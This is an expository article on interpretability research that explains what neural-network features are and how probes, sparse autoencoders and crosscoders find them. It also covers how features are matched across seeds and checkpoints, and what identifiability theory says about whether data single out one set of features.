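# Stability and perspective-dependence of the features neural networks learn

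## What a feature is and how features are found

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers usually describe this in terms of features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network's internal activity appears to represent, for example that a text is about tennis. Researchers need such descriptions because developers design the training process that produces a network's capabilities, but nobody writes its inner workings by hand. In almost all cases, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities. Researchers disagree about whether features are fixed, so that any careful analysis would find the same ones, or whether they depend on the amount of training, the surrounding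 text and the analyst's method.

### Activation vectors, directions and training

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Given the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the model splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and produces new lists. The list that one layer produces for one token is an activation vector. Some models, called embedding models, produce a single vector for a whole text; the two that Peng and colleagues studied produce vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. The representation at a layer is the map from inputs to these vectors.

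A list of d numbers can be seen as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Multiplying an activation vector and a direction entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, which measures how far the vector extends along the direction. The inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

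All of this depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside each layer. They start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Training then runs the network on a very large amount of text and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. The headline has a different activation vector at every checkpoint, so a claim about how "the model" represents tennis is a claim about the model at one checkpoint.

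### Three uses of the word "feature"

There is no agreed definition of a feature, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might use and nobody has yet recognised. They preferred to define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron (a single entry of the activation vector), and conceded that this is slightly circular.

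For questions about stability, the more important distinction is among three things the literature calls "features". An input property is a fact about the text, for example that the headline is about tennis, names Novak Djokovic, reports a decisive win, or has seven words. A network's feature is a variable inside the network that one layer encodes and later layers use. An extracted feature is a unit that an analysis tool returns, typically a direction together with a rule for how strongly each input activates it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool's units "latents" because the analysis is supposed to establish whether they coincide with the network's features.

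In the headline example, the properties of the input, the variables the network computes with, and the information an analyst can read from the activations can easily differ. The headline has seven words, but the network may well have no variable for that. The network may also compute with something that isn't a property of the headline. Wattenberg and Viégas distinguish features of the input from features of intermediate processing and of the output. After the token "Title", for example, a layer might carry a variable for "a score or a date comes next", and an analyst who looks only for what the input texts have in common would describe it badly. An analyst can also read a property that the network doesn't use. The word "Wimbledon" makes it almost certain that the match took place in England, so an analyst could work this out from the activation vectors even if no later layer uses it.

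A tool that extracts features can also merge variables that the network keeps separate. Suppose that tennis and England mostly appear together in the analyst's collection of texts. A tool with few units may return a single "tennis in England" unit, even though the network has a variable for each and an article on the French Open involves only tennis. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word when the two appear together but doesn't work for describing a tree on its own.

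### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

How might a layer encode a property at all? The usual answer is that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In the notation of Peng and colleagues, this linear representation hypothesis reads

f(x) = Az(x).

Here x is the input (the headline) and f(x) is its activation vector of d numbers. z(x) is a much longer list of M numbers that give the strength in x of each feature the layer can encode, so the number for tennis is large and the number for algebraic geometry is zero. A is a table with d rows and M columns, and its i-th column, aᵢ, is the direction of feature i. For the headline, the formula might give 0.9 times the tennis direction, plus 0.7 times the Djokovic direction, plus 0.4 times the England direction, plus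 a few dozen more terms, with every other term zero (the numbers are invented). Only the step from z(x) to f(x) has to be linear. The computation that finds the features in the raw text, such as recognizing that a match was one-sided, can be arbitrarily complicated.

Peng and colleagues add two conditions. First, z(x) must be sparse, with at most K nonzero entries, because any one text involves few of the things texts can be about. Second, the features must be recoverable, meaning that some function g satisfies g(Az(x)) = z(x). Otherwise, later layers could not access them.

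Recovery would be trivial if M were no larger than d and all the directions were at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, however, layers hold more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. The overlap between such directions causes interference, which means that reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

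A small example, which Shi and colleagues work through in general form, shows when superposition works. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, "tennis", "England" and "final", with directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −½. For a text with only tennis, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero, as the common ReLU operation does, recovers the features exactly. For a text with tennis and England, both at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step recovers the right features at half strength. For a text like the headline, with all three equally present, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. A text with none of the three also gives zero, so no method can tell the two apart from the activation vector. Superposition therefore needs sparsity. Elhage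 and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data and said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the features are read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation (the vector is a weighted sum of directions) from linear accessibility (the next layer can recover each feature's strength with one linear operation). Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If K features are active at once, a single linear map that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to K², according to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, while a slower search for the sparsest explanation can work with a number proportional to K. In both cases the number of dimensions depends on M only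 through a logarithm, so the total number of features can be very large.

Superposition could also explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things, although Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular directions has the same effect. Either way, analysts look for directions and do not expect one neuron per feature.

### Probes

A probe starts from an input property that the analyst has chosen. For tennis, the analyst collects texts about tennis (label y = 1) and texts about other things (y = 0), runs them through the network, and records the activation vector h of each at one layer. A linear probe computes

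p = σ(w·h + c),

where w is a list of d weights, w·h is its inner product with h, c is a single number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the text is about tennis. Fitting the probe means choosing w and c to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible. The analyst then scores it on fresh texts. Scaled to length one, w is the probe's direction for tennis.

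A high score means that a linear rule can recover the property from the vectors. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, since even randomly initialised networks make broad families of input properties linearly recoverable, as Shi and colleagues note. To show use, the analyst has to intervene, e.g., by changing h along the direction and measuring the effect on the output.

A low probe score also does not prove that a feature is absent. Suppose two independent features, each either present or absent, share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = z₁ − z₂. If they are equally rare, setting negative values of h to zero recovers z₁ almost perfectly, and doing the same to −h recovers z₂. The best linear probe, however, explains no more than half of the variance of either feature.

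Two good probes for the same property may also find different directions. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Btᵢ₋₁, where B is a fixed matrix. Their hypothetical example concerns toxic language, but the same reasoning applies to tennis. If v is the direction for "this word concerns tennis", then Bv becomes the direction for "the previous word concerned tennis". When "Title" follows "Wimbledon" in a headline, its vector therefore includes Bv. A probe fitted on many kinds of tokens may find v + Bv, while one fitted only on last tokens may find Bv. Both probes predict well, but neither direction is necessarily the best one for changing what the model writes next.

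### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It is a small second network, which the analyst trains on the activation vectors of the first while the first stays frozen. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to models up to GPT-4, an activation vector h goes through an encoder, a selection step and a decoder:

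s = E(h − b)

ẑ = TopK(s)

ĥ = Dẑ + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and multiplies by a table E with m rows, which gives m scores, one for each unit. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that unit's direction, a column of D, adds the results together and puts the offset back. In effect, as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes it, the SAE picks k vectors out of m and rebuilds the input from their weighted sum. The columns of D form the dictionary, m is its size and k is the sparsity level. Training adjusts E, D and b, from a random start with a seed of its own, to make the reconstruction loss

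L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

small, i.e., the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. With m = 16,384 and k = 64, one of the settings that Peng and colleagues used, the headline's vector receives 16,384 scores, TopK wipes out 16,320 of them, and 64 directions do the rebuilding. Names come last. The analyst looks at the texts that activate a unit most strongly, sees that they all concern Wimbledon, and labels it accordingly.

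The decoder has the same form as f(x) = Az(x), with D in place of A and ẑ in place of z(x), and SAEs are appealing because of this similarity. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with k = 1, because it would have a direction for each one, and would reveal no structure. The analyst must also choose m without knowing M. Some of the m units may end up unused. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units stop activating during training, and even with them, 7% of the 16 million units in their largest dictionary were inactive.

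Combining probing with dictionary learning provides a partial check. For each of 61 labelled properties, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each unit's score and kept the best result across the dictionary. This links extracted features to properties of the input, but it doesn't show what the network uses in its computation. Gao and colleagues also concede that the method assumes a good deal about which features are natural.

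### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE is trained on one layer of one network, and the numbering of its units is arbitrary. If unit 807 responds to tennis in an SAE trained on an early checkpoint, unit 807 in an SAE trained on a later checkpoint may respond to something unrelated. An analyst who wants to track the tennis feature through training must therefore use some rule to match units across SAEs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this step as error-prone.

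A crosscoder avoids the pairing by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints. For each input, it computes a single sparse list ẑ from the activation vectors at every checkpoint, and rebuilds the vector of each checkpoint t with that checkpoint's own decoder, ĥ⁽ᵗ⁾ = D⁽ᵗ⁾ẑ + b⁽ᵗ⁾. The loss sums the errors over all t. Unit 807 has one activation for the headline but a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint, so the vector can change direction, lengthen or shrink to nothing during training. *Learning to Read Out* applies the idea to the weights that convert the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and adds a gate that can switch a unit off at a given checkpoint. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary across several language models.

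Crosscoder studies infer a unit's history from the lengths of its decoder vectors at different checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) converts these lengths into a ratio between 0 and 1 that indicates whether a unit is specific to one checkpoint or shared by several. *ChronoLens* (2026) counts a unit as shared if its longest decoder vector is at most four times its shortest, and warns that a widely used sparsity penalty can shrink these vectors unevenly and so make a shared unit look specific. A more basic problem is that a crosscoder uses the same unit numbering at every checkpoint by design, so unit 807's presence at every checkpoint is no evidence that the network had a tennis variable throughout.

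### Three questions and two kinds of stability

With these terms defined, we can state three questions precisely. The first is whether a network's way of encoding tennis settles or keeps changing if the network sees ten times as much text. The second is about similarity. A representation places some inputs, and some features, near each other and others far apart, with tennis presumably closer to badminton than to algebraic geometry. We need tests to tell whether such a pattern is real and whether two networks share it. The third question is whether "the tennis feature" means anything apart from the surrounding sentence and the method that found it. Some researchers doubt that a network has one true set of features to find.

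Each of these questions can be asked about the network or about the tool used to find features, and the answers may differ. If an analyst trains two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same frozen network with different seeds and finds a unit for tennis in only one, the instability comes from the extraction, because the network hasn't changed. If the analyst instead trains one SAE on an early checkpoint and another on a late one, and again finds the unit in only one, the network may have changed or the second SAE may simply have come out differently. The analyst can't tell which from this comparison alone.

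Agreement between repetitions is also ambiguous. If two features always occur together in the analyst's texts, no dictionary fitted to those texts can separate them, as Peng and colleagues note, and every repetition may return the same blend. That blend would be perfectly stable even though no single variable in the network matched it.

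## When two features count as the same

To report that a feature survived a change of seed, an analyst first has to decide which unit in the new dictionary, if any, counts as the same feature. Unit numbers can't settle this because they are arbitrary, and a label such as "tennis" can't settle it either. Every stability figure therefore depends on a rule for sameness, and a different rule can turn a high figure into a low one even if the network and the dictionaries stay the same.

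### Four rules

Let unit i come from one dictionary and unit j from another, both trained on the same layer of the same network. Unit i has direction vᵢ and activation uᵢ(x) on text x, so it adds uᵢ(x)vᵢ to the rebuilt activation vector.

The direction rule compares two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, vᵢ·vⱼ. This takes little compute because it requires no texts, but it only makes sense if both directions lie in the same space. Features from two separately trained networks don't meet this condition, because the networks have no axes in common.

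The activation rule compares the units' responses over a set of texts, usually by their correlation:

corr(i, j) = mean[(uᵢ − ūᵢ)(uⱼ − ūⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here ū is a unit's average activation over the texts and σ is its standard deviation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that leaves out ū, mean(uᵢuⱼ) / √(mean(uᵢ²) · mean(uⱼ²)). It is 0 if the units are never active together and 1 if their activations are always in the same proportion. Either version can compare units from different networks, but the result holds only for the chosen texts.

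The removal rule compares what happens to the network's output without each unit. The analyst subtracts the unit's contribution from the activation vector h, runs the remaining layers F, and records the change Δᵢ(x) = F(h − uᵢvᵢ) − F(h). Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measures the disagreement between two units as

ε = Σ‖Δⱼ − Δᵢ‖² / Σ‖Δᵢ‖²,

summed over a set of inputs, and accepts a pair if ε is at most 0.25. A second unit whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes. Suvorikova and colleagues take the cosine of the two changes instead, which ignores a constant difference in size.

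The subspace rule applies to groups of units. Two groups count as the same if every direction in each group is a weighted sum of directions in the other. To measure partial agreement between two r-dimensional subspaces, describe each by r perpendicular directions of length one, p₁ to pᵣ and q₁ to qᵣ, and compute

overlap = (1/r) Σ (pₐ·q_b)²

over all r² pairs. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles.

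### Where the rules disagree

Two units may share a direction that represents tennis, while one responds only to men's matches and the other only to women's. The cosine similarity between their directions is 1, but the units are never active together, and removing each one affects different texts.

In a collection where every text about Wimbledon is equally about England, a "Wimbledon" unit and an "England" unit with perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0 and a correlation of 1. Removing either unit has the same effect if the later layers use only the sum of the two readings, but removing the England unit does nothing if those layers ignore the England direction.

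| Case | Direction | Activation | Removal | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, separate texts | same | different | different | same |
| Perpendicular, always together, later layers use the sum | different | same | same | different |
| Perpendicular, always together, later layers ignore one | different | same | different | different |

Every pair of rules gives different results for at least one case in the table, except direction and subspace. These two are nearly equivalent for a single unit, so telling them apart requires a group of units, as in the worked example at the end of this section.

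Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a pair can have cosine 1 and activation similarity 0, or the reverse, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, so these cases need not result from poor training. Similarity in activation and similarity in the effect of removal are less independent. If the later layers are linear, the cosine between the output changes from removing each unit equals the units' activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers have transformed them. Two units can then have the same effect only if they are active together. In a real network, the later layers are not linear, so two units could have the same effect even if their activations differ on texts where neither unit affects the output.

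In practice, direction can be a good guide to activation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked units that had a close direction in every other seed's dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. At two of the sparsity levels they tried, the activations of these units and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90.

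Removal is a harder test. Li ran it on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder rows (the weights that determine what a unit responds to). In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed. A smaller share failed in the two later-layer settings (281 of 1,338 and 226 of 2,016). As a check, Li made copies of each dictionary that kept every direction but reassigned the encoder rows among the units. All 640 resulting pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

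A short calculation explains why a cosine of 0.7 is so weak a guarantee. Before any later layer runs, the two units add uᵢvᵢ and uⱼvⱼ. Expanding the square of their difference and dividing by the size of the first contribution gives Li's formula for the error at that layer,

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the directions, ρ is the activation similarity (without subtracting averages), and r is the size of the second unit's activations relative to the first's. The most favourable r is cρ, which leaves an error of 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching activations, the error is still 0.51, twice what Li tolerates. To get down to 0.25, the product cρ must be at least 0.87.

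The error at the layer can differ from the error at the output, but applying the same limit of 0.25 to the layer error mispredicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One of these exceptions persisted on fresh images, where the later layers amplified an error of 0.18 at the layer to 0.45 at the output.

### Matching whole dictionaries

Comparing two dictionaries requires a way to choose which units to compare, as well as a rule for comparing them. Many-to-one matching pairs each unit in the first dictionary with its most similar unit in the second, even if several units share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit exactly once and chooses the pairing π that maximises the total similarity, which is Σᵢ vᵢ·v_π(i) under the direction rule. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

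Both procedures are older than sparse autoencoders. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image networks of the same design from different random starts and compared individual neurons and filters by correlating their activations over a large set of images. Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network. The share with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer and 92% in the fourth.

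Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using few units. On average, about five units were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second. They concluded that some units recur individually, while others recur only as groups that span a common subspace. The predictions were poor in the deeper layers, where one-to-one matching had also done worst, so the evidence for matching groups comes mainly from the first two layers.

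They also suggested why forced pairs can mislead. If one network covers the subspace of human faces with six filters and another with five, one-to-one matching must give the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) make the general point formally in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*: a unit can be another's best available partner, by both encoder and decoder, without being very similar to it. One-to-one matching therefore also needs a minimum similarity.

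Many-to-one matching has a different weakness, because its result depends on which dictionary it starts from. Suppose the first dictionary has one tennis unit and the second has three with the same direction, each active on a third of the tennis texts. Matching from the first dictionary to the second pairs the tennis unit with one of the three, while matching in the other direction pairs all three with the single tennis unit. One-to-one matching would pair only one of the three with it and match the other two with whatever units remain.

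Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the choice by letting a unit's weight (its share of the dictionary's total squared activation) spread over several partners. If the tennis unit corresponds to three equal parts, each receives a third of its weight. The activation similarity of each part to the whole is √(1/3), or 0.58, so a strict threshold on that measure would yield no match.

For sparse autoencoders, the choice between the two matching procedures has made little difference so far. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two procedures matched sets of units that overlapped by about 98% in GPT-2. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the choice had almost no effect on the share of matched units.

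### What a threshold of 0.7 means

Most of these studies count two units as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold comes from exploratory work on a slightly different question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added units from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Units whose highest cosine similarity to any unit in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction because they added something new. Units above 0.7 tended to make it worse because they duplicated what was already there. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the same team set the threshold at 0.4.

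Others have used the same number in stricter or looser scores. Paulo and Belrose call a unit shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give it the same partner, and both cosines are at least 0.7. They also found that the cosines of matched pairs fell into a high group and a low group, which makes a threshold between the two less arbitrary. The exact threshold still matters somewhat. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell for every type of autoencoder they compared, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

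A cosine threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart, so different features can match. Suppose "tennis" and "England" have perpendicular directions, and another dictionary contains an equal blend of the two, (tennis + England)/√2. The blend has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as the same feature as both. If it were the same as both in the ordinary sense, "tennis" and "England" would also be the same as each other, but their cosine is 0. An equal blend of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it matches none of them.

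The threshold does rule out coincidence. In d dimensions, the cosine between a given direction and a random one averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the Pythia-70M layer that Lim and colleagues studied, d is 512 and the standard deviation is 0.044. The largest of n such cosines is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so the best match for a given direction among n random ones is at most about

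√((2 ln n)/d) = √((2 × 9.01)/512) ≈ 0.19

for a dictionary of n = 8,192. A cosine of 0.7 would be almost 16 standard deviations out. Two random dictionaries of this size form 67 million pairs, and the probability that even one of them reaches 0.7 is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

Trained dictionaries aren't random, and their directions may bunch together, so Lim and colleagues rotated one of their trained dictionaries at random. This keeps all the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. Again, no pair reached 0.7.

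Scores without a threshold need more care because unrelated dictionaries do not score zero. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would have an average best cosine of nearly 0.2. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every score beside the value for random dictionaries. It finds that when training uses little compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity of the directions is still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

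### The same subspace with no matching features

Let the first dictionary consist of three perpendicular directions, e₁ for "tennis", e₂ for "England" and e₃ for "final". To get the second dictionary, apply the matrix

R = (1/3) [[2, 2, −1], [2, −1, 2], [−1, 2, 2]]

to each of them. The columns of R give the new directions:

b₁ = (2e₁ + 2e₂ − e₃)/3

b₂ = (2e₁ − e₂ + 2e₃)/3

b₃ = (−e₁ + 2e₂ + 2e₃)/3

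Each vector has length one, since (4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 1, and any two are perpendicular. For example, the inner product of b₁ and b₂ is (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. R is strictly a reflection, because its determinant is −1, but swapping two of its columns turns it into a rotation and only renumbers the units. The second dictionary is therefore a rotated copy of the first.

The cosine of eₐ and b_b is the entry of R in row a and column b. Six of the nine cosines are 0.67 and three are −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so feature agreement is 0% under both one-to-one and many-to-one matching. One-to-one matching also has no unique answer here, because pairing e₁, e₂ and e₃ with b₁, b₃ and b₂ gives a total cosine of 2, and so does pairing them with b₂, b₁ and b₃.

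For the subspaces, the overlap is a third of the sum of the nine squared cosines:

(1/3)(6 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9) = 1

Subspace agreement is 100%, because (2b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃)/3 = e₁, and similar sums give e₂ and e₃.

The 0% depends heavily on how the analyst measures agreement. With a threshold of 0.65, feature agreement would be 100%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average best cosine and the fraction of units whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. For these two dictionaries, the average would be 0.67 and the fraction would be 0.

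The opposite disagreement is also easy to construct. Tilting each eₐ by 45 degrees into its own new dimension gives a second dictionary of vectors (eₐ + fₐ)/√2, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are perpendicular to everything else. Every unit then has a match at 0.71, but the two subspaces share only the zero vector and their overlap is 50%.

Two dictionaries can span the same subspace without being interchangeable. The first dictionary can represent a text that is only about tennis with one unit. The second needs all three of its units, with strengths 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and an autoencoder with non-negative activations can't produce the −1/3. The subspace rule ignores sparsity, which is the reason for using these dictionaries.

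The rule is also uninformative for whole dictionaries, since 8,192 directions will normally span all 512 dimensions whatever they represent. It is informative only for smaller groups, and even these can overlap substantially by chance, because two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average. Gerasimov and colleagues report that units which rarely reappear individually still span similar subspaces from one seed to the next. By their measure of effective dimension, those subspaces take up roughly 60% of the layer, so even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%.

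## Whether data can single out one set of features

Two dictionaries may disagree because the analyst had too little data or trained them badly. Some disagreement could remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, a possibility that statisticians study as a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data, a definition that *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) states formally. If two sets of parameters produce the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them. Unlimited training text may therefore not determine how a network encodes tennis, and even once the network is frozen, unlimited activation vectors may not determine which dictionary an analyst extracts from it.

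### Rotating a hidden layer

The simplest network with this problem has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. It turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and those into an output y = W₂h. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the new output is

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before for every input.

Suppose x consists of two numbers, the strengths of "tennis" and "England" in a text. Both weight matrices start as the identity, so the first hidden unit responds only to tennis and the second only to England. Now let Q be a rotation by 45 degrees:

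Q = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

A text about tennis alone, x = (1, 0), now gives h = (0.71, 0.71), and a text about England alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). Each hidden unit responds to both topics, but the second layer undoes the rotation, so the output stays the same. If training rewards only correct outputs, the network with separate units and the one with mixed units score equally well on any amount of text.

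A rotation preserves the angle between the two topics, but other choices of Q can change it. With Q = [[1, 0.9], [0, 0.44]], the hidden vectors for tennis and England become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.90, while the output stays the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal set of weights for networks of this kind. These weights can vary in even more ways than Q allows, because the hidden layer can carry information that the output doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. In their illustration, a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly.

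### What breaks the symmetry

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss, which is a form of regularisation. If a network with one hidden unit needs w₂w₁ = 4, the weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) do equally well, but their squares sum to 17 and 8, so the penalty favours (2, 2) or, equally, (−2, −2). For larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that minimising the sum of squared weights removes the unneeded information and fixes all lengths and angles among the hidden vectors. It doesn't fix their directions, because rotating or reflecting the hidden layer leaves the sum unchanged. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden layer in this way, but robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't.

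Nonlinear steps do more to fix the directions. Put a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between the two layers of the tennis network. The hidden vector (1, −1) then becomes (1, 0). If the first layer rotates by 45 degrees, the same vector arrives as (1.41, 0), passes through the ReLU unchanged, and becomes (1, −1) again when the second layer undoes the rotation. The rotation has therefore changed the output. An analyst can still renumber the hidden units, or double one unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the output. Deep networks have further symmetries, and in simulations Braun and colleagues found that nonlinear networks, too, can compute the same function with different representations. A nonlinear step also ties a representation to particular axes only where it acts on each number separately. If one weight matrix feeds directly into another, the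 representation between them can still be rotated freely.

A sparsity assumption helps in a different way, because the analyst makes it without changing the network. Suppose most texts given to the rotated linear network concern only one of the two topics. The hidden vectors for those texts then lie along two lines, one through (0.71, 0.71) and the other through (−0.71, 0.71), and an analyst who looks for sparse features will pick these lines as the feature directions. The features are the same as in the original network, although neither coincides with a hidden unit.

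### Latent factors behind the data

Research on independent component analysis (ICA) gives reasons to doubt that data have only one set of underlying causes, which a network would have to discover as features. ICA tries to recover independent hidden factors from observed mixtures of them.

If the factors are mixed linearly, whether the data can single them out depends on their distribution. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the data can't reveal the original axes. Two sparse factors form a cross, so a rotation would be visible. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review the general result that the linear model is identifiable when the factors are non-Gaussian.

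Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than trivial ways. This is because, for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁.

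For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights, produced by two independent causes, genes and diet. An analyst can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This relative weight is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the weight exactly. An analyst who asks only for independent factors could therefore report height and relative weight or, starting from weight instead, weight and relative height. Both answers fit the data perfectly, however many people the analyst measures, and neither has to correspond to genes and diet. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component on this criterion.

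Later results restore uniqueness by adding assumptions. One approach uses an extra observed variable, such as the time of each measurement, that changes the distribution of the factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes that the mixing is sparse, and recovers the factors up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one.

The negative result undermines the argument that any network trained on enough text must learn the same features because the text has only one possible set of causes. It doesn't show that SAEs must fail, because these theorems concern the causes of the data, while an SAE is used to find the variables inside a network and rebuilds the network's vectors linearly.

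### Models determined up to a linear map

There is also a positive result for a large class of networks, including most language models. A language model's last step usually computes the probability that token y follows text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last activation vector, g(y) is a learned vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what follows if a second model, with its own f′ and g′, assigns exactly the same probabilities.

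Consider the odds of "title" against "theorem" after a given text. The denominator cancels, both models give the same odds, and taking logarithms yields

(g(title) − g(theorem))·f(x) = (g′(title) − g′(theorem))·f′(x).

Every pair of tokens gives such an equation. Take d pairs, where d is the length of f(x), and make their differences the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

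f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

L and L′ don't depend on the text, so one fixed matrix converts the first model's last-layer vectors into the second's. The diversity condition requires that d suitable pairs exist. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, a requirement that is easy to meet because vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens and activation vectors have at most thousands of entries.

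The conclusion covers only the last layer, and the matrix may stretch the space, so the cosine between tennis and badminton can differ between models. The proof also requires exactly equal probabilities and gives no bound for models whose predictions are only similar. Roeder and colleagues therefore tested real networks. In small image networks trained from different starting weights, the representations became more linearly similar with more data and more hidden units, which they varied from 64 to 8,192. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers. This result fits the theorem but supports it only weakly, because models of different sizes don't make the same predictions.

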